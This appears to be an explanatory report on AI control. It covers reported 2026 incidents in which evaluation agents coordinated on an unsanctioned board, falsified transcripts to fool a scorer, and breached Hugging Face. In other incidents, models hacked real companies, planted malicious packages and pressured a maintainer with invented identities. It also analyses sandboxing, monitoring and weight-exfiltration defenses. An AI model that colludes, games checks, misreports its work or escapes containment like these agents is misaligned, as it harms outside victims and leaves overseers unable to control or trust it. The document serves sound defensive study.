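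Developers are still far from running that many AIs at once. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Karnofsky's hypothetical population is ten thousand times larger, and each AI in it can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer.

A large population of AI systems is not a threat if its members work against one another. Karnofsky argues that systems owned by different companies and governments will hold each other in check, as some people expect, only while they side with their owners. If they side with each other, the threat depends on their total number and the resources they control. He says almost nothing about how they would organize themselves, beyond a guess in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. His post assumes they would be willing to cooperate. In July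 2026, OpenAI's agents provided the first substantial evidence about whether AI systems would cooperate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It tested the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. From July 7, researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough compute to run for days. They meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

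Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves.

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave messages for other agents on a shared internal service, and it asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

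These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation that reconstructed the events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. Cotra also wrote the story about Alex and later made a forecast based on the attack.

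Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the evaluation and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way, so they spent the following days trying to fool that scorer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the flags.

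The agents organized quickly. One with a large remaining budget took over the work of the agent that had started the board, and it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents formed teams, agreed on who controlled shared resources and let one another veto risky steps. After a case of mistaken identity, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

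Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Several had to be persuaded. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they had less to lose. Still, many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

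The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. The agents hoped to find records of other evaluation runs there that would reveal how the scorer worked. They began looking for credentials on July 9 and found working ones the next day. Early on July 11, one agent extracted data from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents stopped their other projects and joined in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on those servers, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

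About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for several hours when it began. They often recognized that the attack was not part of their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and it is unclear how much of their coordination helped and how much only distracted them. The evidence for Karnofsky's premise is therefore stronger that agents will cooperate than that cooperating makes them more effective. Agents with separate tasks and scores cooperated without anyone asking them to, including agents running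 on two different models. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to channels it had not approved.

### Falsified transcripts and agents that held back

Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, many looked for ways to change them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified recorded commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed. All of these cases were small and obvious tests. They think the true share is somewhat higher, because the AI model they used to search the transcripts missed some cases. They saw no agent succeed in rewriting the earlier part of its transcript, which would have removed the evidence that it had seen the flag, but they could not rule this out, since a successful rewrite might leave no trace.

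OpenAI's account is more reassuring. The company writes in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the monitors rely on a separate record. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on August 26, and neither explains the difference.

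For audit sampling, an altered record is worse than a missing one because it can lead a reviewer to clear an agent they should have suspected. In July, a careful reviewer could still have caught the agents, because they had to prepare the falsification with actions that remained visible in the transcript and they discussed it openly in their reasoning. A search for agents trying to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would look only at their actions. Agents that wanted to deceive human reviewers would have a reason to disguise their reasoning as well.

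A few agents held back. One recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another had gained the power to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it, though it kept investigating with access it should not have had. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that vetoed it had earlier found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

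None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. These agents reasoned that reporting was not part of their task or that they had no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. A developer could give every agent a simple way to report other agents. This might have led the one agent that refused to take part to warn a human, but with 700 agents attacking, it would have given little protection.

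### What the defenses did

OpenAI's command interception was not running. The company had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products to measure the models' full abilities, and it had not connected the reviewing agent that checks risky steps in Codex. In preliminary experiments on some of the transcripts, OpenAI later found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The attack is therefore weak evidence against command interception, though it does show that a developer may switch it off in the tests where the models are most dangerous.

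Blocking most attempts gives less protection, however, when many agents can try. Suppose a reviewer blocks 95% of attempts at some dangerous step and 100 agents each try it once. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one agent gets through is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. That agent can then tell the others what worked. Repetition helps the agents here because they need only one success, unlike in audit sampling, where it helps the reviewer, who needs to catch only one bad action.

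The developer can reverse this advantage by pausing every agent in the evaluation as soon as the reviewer blocks one attempt. The agents then have only a 5% chance of getting an attempt through before the reviewer blocks one. However, a single false alarm also stops every agent's work.

The sandbox was running, but it failed to isolate the agents from each other or from the internet. Each agent had its own closed environment, but all of these environments connected to the same internal service, which the agents could use to communicate. Some later used it to reach the internet as well. OpenAI had already deleted the messages on a previous board and, on July 6, rebuilt the service after agents in an earlier run took control of it. The evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight, and by the next afternoon they had a new board. OpenAI had closed the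 openings it knew about but left a shared service in place. After the attack, it removed the service from these environments.

OpenAI was not auditing these runs at the time. Even a small sample would probably have revealed the message board. If reviewers had read a random 1% of all transcripts, they would on average have read those of about 12 of the 1,200 agents on the board. With an 80% chance of recognizing the problem in each, they would have had less than a one in 10,000 chance of missing it altogether. Sampling works better against large-scale coordination than against a single decisive act, which it tends to miss. But the reviewers would have had to work quickly, because only about two and a half days passed between the first message on the board and the first theft of data from Hugging Face's servers.

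Detecting that agents are conspiring is also much easier than establishing what they have done. For most of the outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered the falsified results only after receiving nearly all the transcripts.

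Internal-deployment security produced the most warnings, but they drew the least response. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using a shared service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4, agents overloaded the service and it broke down. Investigators found that someone had taken control of it, and OpenAI repaired the weakness and restarted the evaluations. According to OpenAI's technical report, its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes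 that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

None of OpenAI's defenses ended the attack, as far as anyone has established. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the eleven that investigators identified as its most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. They suspect some outside process shut the agents down, because none of the agents had expected to run out of budget together. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

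Hugging Face was also the first to recognize the attack, and it disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 19, OpenAI's security tool detected agents inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they had gained extensive control. The following day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them in response to the attack, which was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible, as the blogger Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

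OpenAI then stopped the evaluations, and by July 25 it had ended all training and use of the research model. Larger pauses followed later in the year. Internal-deployment security worked only after the agents had lost their access to Hugging Face.

### Harm that no single agent commits

Each of these defenses mainly evaluates one agent at a time, but a group can divide a harmful project into parts that look less harmful separately. During the attack, one agent read data that other agents had already taken from Hugging Face's servers and posted publicly, without accessing the servers itself. Someone who reviewed only that agent's actions would have seen it open a few public files.

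Agents can also build on the work of others that have already stopped. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier attackers had left behind and used it to regain control of the shared service. Stopping a run does not remove what its agents have stored elsewhere, and a reviewer who looks only at the new run will not see how its agents got their head start. OpenAI similarly concludes that agents can combine weaknesses and permissions in its infrastructure into a route that someone assessing each weakness separately may miss.

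Approval from other agents can also confuse a reviewer. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The AI model that first analyzed the transcript did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had another model check the case, its review suggested that the behavior might be less concerning because the agent had permission from the message board. But the board consisted of other agents, none of which had authority to give permission.

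Many of the agents in July's attack did things that were obviously wrong, and OpenAI's reviewer would apparently have flagged most of these without any information about the group, so the attack is not a pure example of harm that exists only in the aggregate. A more careful group might give its members tasks that all looked innocent. To detect such a group, a developer would have to look across runs for signs such as unexpected communication, many agents suddenly turning to the same target, or one agent using information that only another could have obtained. The developer would also have to be able to stop the whole group at once, or the remaining agents could continue the work.

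This would be harder at the scale Karnofsky describes. The investigators needed automated analysis to understand a few days of activity by 1,200 agents, and it used about $400,000 worth of computation, which OpenAI provided for free. Nobody could investigate 300 million agents this way without handing nearly all the work to other AI systems, which might belong to the same group.

### The terms of the investigation

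Most of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from an inquiry whose terms OpenAI helped set. OpenAI limited it to events between June 26 and July 13, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions and did not assess the company's safeguards, how the behavior had developed in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run experiments on the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

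OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the places they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment. But they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Some readers objected that an inquiry cannot be independent if its subject chooses the dates, controls access and can redact the findings.

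The investigators also relied on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes that they sometimes noticed only much later, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying deliberately, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

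Despite these limits, the scale of the coordination is well established. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data, and they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to agents in their final set of transcripts. Their conclusions about motives and deception are less certain because they depend more on the judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was biased toward excusing the agents, the investigators probably underestimated the agents' deception.

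### A passing score and lasting control

The two published accounts disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

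Alex, in Cotra's story, also begins by pursuing a good score. It comes to seek lasting control because people who can correct it can also take its reward away. The agents in July showed little sign of seeking such control. They tried to deceive an automated scorer and get past security checks, but investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people. Most seem to have treated OpenAI's staff as irrelevant to the problem they were solving.

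They acquired power even though their aim was limited. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were partly just exploring what they could reach. This supports the view, common to all the 2022 stories, that access is useful for almost any goal. Defenders therefore cannot wait for evidence that agents want to take over, because agents can do much of the same damage without wanting to.

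The difference in motive matters more for what might have prevented the attack. OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software from its products. Such instructions may be enough to restrain an agent that pushes past limits because it is absorbed in a task. But Alex would follow them for as long as it expected to be caught disobeying, and OpenAI would see the same reassuring result.

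The agents also had no plan for losing their access. When Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, one thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the board that its credentials no longer worked. In the 2022 stories, the AI systems prepare for this by securing servers that people cannot shut down.

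## Breaking out of the sandbox and into other systems

To control servers that people cannot shut down, an AI system needs a route to them from the computer where it runs, a way to get into them, and a way to keep its access after the owner notices or the run ends.

If a sandbox has no outside connection, the agent can't reach machines elsewhere, however good it is at breaking into them. Command interception can stop an attempt to open a way out of the sandbox or enter another machine, while audit sampling can only find the attempt later. Internal-deployment security matters most for preventing an agent from keeping access, because stopping the agent doesn't cancel the credentials it has stolen or close the accounts it has opened. A developer can clean up its own systems but has to rely on other owners to clean up theirs.

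The 2026 incidents differ mainly in how the agents were able to reach other systems. Some agents ran in an environment left open by mistake, some got past a working barrier, and some had internet access that the testers had granted.

### Internet access left on by mistake

Irregular, a security-testing firm, builds some of the evaluations that AI developers use to measure how well their models can hack. In these evaluations, the model has to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's computer. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during these evaluations. Internet access had been left on by mistake, and the instructions did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

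In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and broke in. According to Anthropic, it took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It came to recognize in every run that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library to get its fictional target to install it. Instead, 15 real systems ran the package in the roughly one hour before the library's security removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to examine them. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. In another exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets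 and broke into one company's application. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outsider's machine, collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's private information.

Little of this took much skill. In the three incidents that Anthropic described in July, weak passwords and similar basic faults were enough.

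Anthropic alerted Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from an exercise that should have been closed. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that a model had broken into a real website with the same name as its fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data. It also reported related incidents involving other labs' models.

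A working sandbox would have prevented all of this. Command interception, had it been switched on, would also have offered many chances to intervene, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within its first 70 actions but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400, because it first had to open accounts and websites' ordinary checks on new users repeatedly delayed it.

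Anthropic later tested its monitors on recordings of the first three incidents, including the filter that checks actions before they run in the automatic mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. The filter would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which the filter was instructed to allow. When Anthropic resumed the recorded runs after a refusal, Opus 4.7 generally abandoned its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again.

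Anthropic's stricter filters against hacking would have blocked all three runs almost immediately because the instructions asked for a cyberattack. Testers can't use such filters when they want to measure hacking. They need a reviewer that can tell a permitted target from a forbidden one, which is hard when the two have the same name. A network that connects only to a list of approved machines avoids this problem because it requires no judgment about the agent's actions.

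### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI left internet access on so that its agents could download tools, as a human attacker could, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of these runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

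In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment built for suspicious code.

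As designed, AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. It did not protect outsiders, because the design included an open connection to them. The maintainer, who knew nothing about the test, in effect served as its command interception.

On July 28, about three days after the activity began, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its machines, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. Monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. AISI restricted network connections in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit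 that judgment quickly enough.

Agents also left behind things that other agents could use. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another lab's agent had left in public. OpenAI's agents had likewise reused what earlier attackers left behind. To end an agent's access, the developer therefore has to find and cancel whatever the agent has left, including on other companies' services. AISI needed GitHub's help to do this.

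### Barriers that agents got past

The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet through a flaw in the software that OpenAI used to limit their access, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The model in training that escaped on September 20 got past a network filter, and OpenAI's live monitors caught it within minutes.

Another case from September is harder to classify. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Albanese's confirmation doesn't show whether the agent had escaped from a sandbox or had internet access from the start.

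| Case | What failed | Who noticed first | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises at Irregular | No working sandbox: a mistake left the internet open | Anthropic and Irregular, in later reviews | Up to about seven months |
| AISI's July runs | Agents misused access that AISI had granted | AISI's general security monitoring | About three days |
| Hugging Face attack | Agents defeated the sandbox through a software flaw | Hugging Face | Days |
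| Training run of September 20 | The model got past a network filter | OpenAI's live monitors | 15 minutes |

How long an agent went unnoticed depended mostly on whether anyone was watching the run, and much less on how the agent had reached the internet.

### Can configuration errors explain the incidents?

Mistakes in setting up the tests seem to explain these events only in part. Anthropic has withdrawn its July view that its own incidents were mainly such mistakes, though it still believes they would not have happened if the environments had been closed as intended. Willison took a similar view of AISI's tests, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. An error in some of AISI's prompts did lead agents to believe they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits, but AISI found the same behavior in runs whose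 prompts contained everything the agent needed.

The models also behaved very differently in the same setup. AISI's figures imply that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The comparison is rough because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents built on what earlier ones had left.

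Anthropic found a similar gap in simulated exercises that models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In other simulated tasks that required testing the limits of the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. The two later models did something severely harmful only in runs where they had correctly said that the environment was fake.

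A training decision by Anthropic may explain part of the difference. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises in which the model meets a legitimate obstacle and earns a reward only for accepting that it cannot finish the task. It trained another version without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct.

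Clearer instructions, which are part of setting up a test, would also have helped. In Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered this to about 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. Mythos 5, whose original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, was harder to restrain. It stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

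AISI examined this further in September with a simulated internet, again with the filters against hacking switched off. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to permit attacks only on listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

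AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be correct, since a model can break fewer rules on average and still commit one serious kind of violation more often, which a developer relying only on the average would miss.

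The configuration argument is therefore right about the immediate cause of most of the incidents, but it doesn't explain why some models exploited the openings and others didn't. It is also a poor defense of sandboxing. A sandbox works only if it is configured correctly, so an opening that nobody knew about is a failure of the sandbox itself.

Suppose a developer runs 200 test environments, and each has a 1% chance of containing an unnoticed opening. The chance that all of them are closed is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If each environment also has a second barrier with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that an agent has a way out of a given environment falls to 0.01%, and the chance that all 200 are closed rises to 0.9999^200, or about 98%. Most of this gain disappears if one mistake can open both barriers. The exercises at Irregular show how far a single mistake can spread, since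 the same faulty environment exposed real organizations to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Testers have since tightened their procedures. Anthropic introduced rules for outside testers and assigned 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. AISI published an account of its security changes on October 1, but in December it disclosed that a network error had placed models further inside a simulated company than it had intended. Nobody outside was at risk, because AISI had turned the internet off for that test, according to Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* in the Hindustan Times. Mistakes like this will keep happening, but a second barrier, such as turning off the internet, can make them harmless.

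### Agents that stopped or tried to stop

Anthropic's research model stopped its attack on its own after it worked out that the machine it had entered had no connection with the exercise and concluded that the target was real. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign because the model was the newest of the three involved.

Anthropic later replayed the run many times from the point where the model had backed away, and the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays. Of the nine models Anthropic tried in this position, Mythos 5.1 stopped most often, at about 14%, and most never stopped. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky. A model's restraint is too unreliable to count on as a defense when it appears this rarely.

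The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop before it had attacked anyone outside the exercise. It had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that it could no longer finish, and gave the command to end the task. A fault in Anthropic's testing software kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other ways to reach its goal and broke into the outsider's system.

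In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

Developers could easily fix both faults with a stop command that works and a person who answers. When an agent asks before it acts, the developer can block a harmful action without having to detect it first. This would have helped with several of the agents of 2026, though a model like Alex would not ask if it expected the developer to refuse.

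### Hardened networks and the 2022 stories

The escape in Branwen's story is the one that a closed sandbox would most clearly have prevented. Like AISI, MoogleBook had left its sandbox connected to the internet for realism. Without that connection, HQU would have needed to find another opening before it could break into outside systems.

Karnofsky's argument depends more on how secure the target machines are. His impression was that security holes are common, and AISI's December results support it. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. The AI agents started without login credentials and had to gain control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack,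 never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms during the test. AISI had also turned off one important protection for technical reasons, and its network error gave the models a head start. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. His advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, includes removing internet access from systems that don't need it, fixing weaknesses within hours and being able to isolate a compromised system quickly. A team that can do this has a good chance against an intruder that needs 15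 hours, but GPT-6 Astra's median had been 42.6 hours, so later models may be faster still.

The result means that strong controls on an AI developer's servers may only delay its own models. In Karnofsky's main version, the AI systems already work on the company's servers and find security holes from inside, so a barrier around the whole company would not stop them. The company would have to separate its internal systems from one another, limit what each agent can reach and watch for intrusions by its own models.

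Sandboxing helps least against Cotra's Alex, because Magma connects Alex to the internet. A sandbox could still protect Magma's records and servers. The closest real parallel is AISI's July runs, where the agents also had permission to be online. The defenses that mattered there were a network alarm and a maintainer who refused to approve suspicious code. With a million copies of Alex at work, many more people would have to be as careful as that maintainer.

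In the incidents at Irregular and AISI, the models themselves stayed on computers that the developers or testers controlled. They had access to other people's systems, but they could not have used it after someone ended the run. A model that had copied its weights elsewhere could have continued.

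## Copying the weights out or running hidden copies inside

A model can keep running after its developer ends its run if there is a copy the developer cannot shut down. The model could copy its weights to outside machines or start a rogue deployment on the developer's own servers, which would survive only while undetected. Anthropic's risk reports assess these as separate pathways. The difference matters for defense because only the first requires moving the weights out of the company's network.

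### What a theft requires

A thief, whether a person or a model, has to get access to the weights, move a very large file, find hardware to run it and avoid discovery throughout. The defender only has to block one of these steps. These defenses don't apply to models whose weights the developer publishes, since nobody has to steal them.

An agent can use a model without having access to its weights, because it only sends requests to the servers that run the model and gets text back. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company restricts direct access to the weights under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. This applies command interception to people,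 and it should also stop an agent that has taken over a single employee's account.

The rule gives less protection on the servers that run the model, because they have to read the weights constantly, without anyone's approval. An agent that took control of such a server could read them without approval too. Encryption has a similar limit, since it protects the stored weights but the servers normally have to decrypt them to run the model.

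Developers can also set traps. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for future safeguards that included fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so an alarm on it should rarely be false. That is a large advantage over a monitor that has to judge whether an agent's behavior is suspicious.

### A limit on outgoing data

The size of the file also helps the defender. Suppose a model has *P* parameters, each takes up *b* bytes, and the developer lets *L* bytes a day leave the environment where the weights are. Copying the model out then takes at least

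*P* × *b* ÷ *L* days

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying it out would take 100 days. HQU's 50 terabytes, which did not set off MoogleBook's alarms in Branwen's story, would have taken almost 14 years at that rate.

Such a limit doesn't require anyone to understand what the model is doing, and it gives other defenses time to work. Suppose the security team has an independent 3% chance of noticing the transfer each day. If the transfer takes one day, the team will probably miss it. If it takes 100 days, the chance of noticing it rises to 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Extra days don't help if a blind spot hides the transfer every day.

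Anthropic adopted limits on outbound data as part of ASL-3 and considered them more experimental than its other measures, most of which follow established practice. In May 2025, it called the limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them until even a thief who had compromised much of its other security would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. It gave no figure for the limits.

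Useful work also sends data out, which makes a limit hard to apply. A public service that gave 500 million answers a day, each about 2,000 bytes long, would send out about a terabyte a day, as much as the whole model in the example. A limit of 10 gigabytes on all of the company's traffic would shut the service down. Limiting only the machines that hold the weights would not avoid the problem, because those machines produce the answers. The developer therefore needs a separate channel that carries only answers, and some way to check that they really are answers.

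Researchers would run into the limit too. Moving a model to another datacenter or to a cloud partner looks much like a theft and would also take 100 days. Training also produces many intermediate versions of a model, each of which may be just as large. The developer will have to make exceptions for some of these transfers, and an agent might find a way to exploit one. Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls as remaining work. The limit must also cover the combined total from all routes, because ten routes that each allow 10 gigabytes would cut the time to ten days.

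To set the limits, Anthropic had to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, and it found that this also helped it detect and respond to other security problems.

### Running the stolen copy

The weights are useless without suitable hardware. A thief would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold a terabyte of weights. An escaped model would have to rent or hijack these machines, pay any bills and keep its access if the owners became suspicious. The developer's four defenses do not cover these machines. Only the owners could shut the copy down, and they might not know what they were hosting.

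AISI has tested models on individual tasks involved in self-replication, meaning the steps a model would have to complete to copy itself and keep running. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that the tests are simplified and that the results do not show that a model could replicate itself under real conditions.

A model's success rate on single steps can be much higher than its success rate on a full replication. If a full replication took four independent steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four in 0.6^4, or about 13%, of attempts. But with 20 independent attempts, it would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Real defenses could lower both numbers, especially if the developer stopped the model after the first failed attempt. The rise in AISI's scores is therefore a better reason to improve those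 defenses than to conclude that escape is likely.

Prevention matters more in this defense than in the other three because the developer can't undo a successful theft. Stolen weights keep working, and the developer can't cancel them as it could a stolen password. Audit sampling might reveal the theft a week later, when the developer could still warn cloud companies and the authorities, but the copy would already exist.

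### Ranking the protection of weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND, is now used as a reference by many developers and security specialists. It defines five security levels and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The report covers 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same name from Irregular, the testing firm whose chief executive was a co-author.

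Security Level 5, the highest, should plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn this level into detailed requirements, starting with measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. A developer that waits until a model is dangerous may therefore be too late to protect it at this level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says it is difficult to reach this level while staying productive and competitive.

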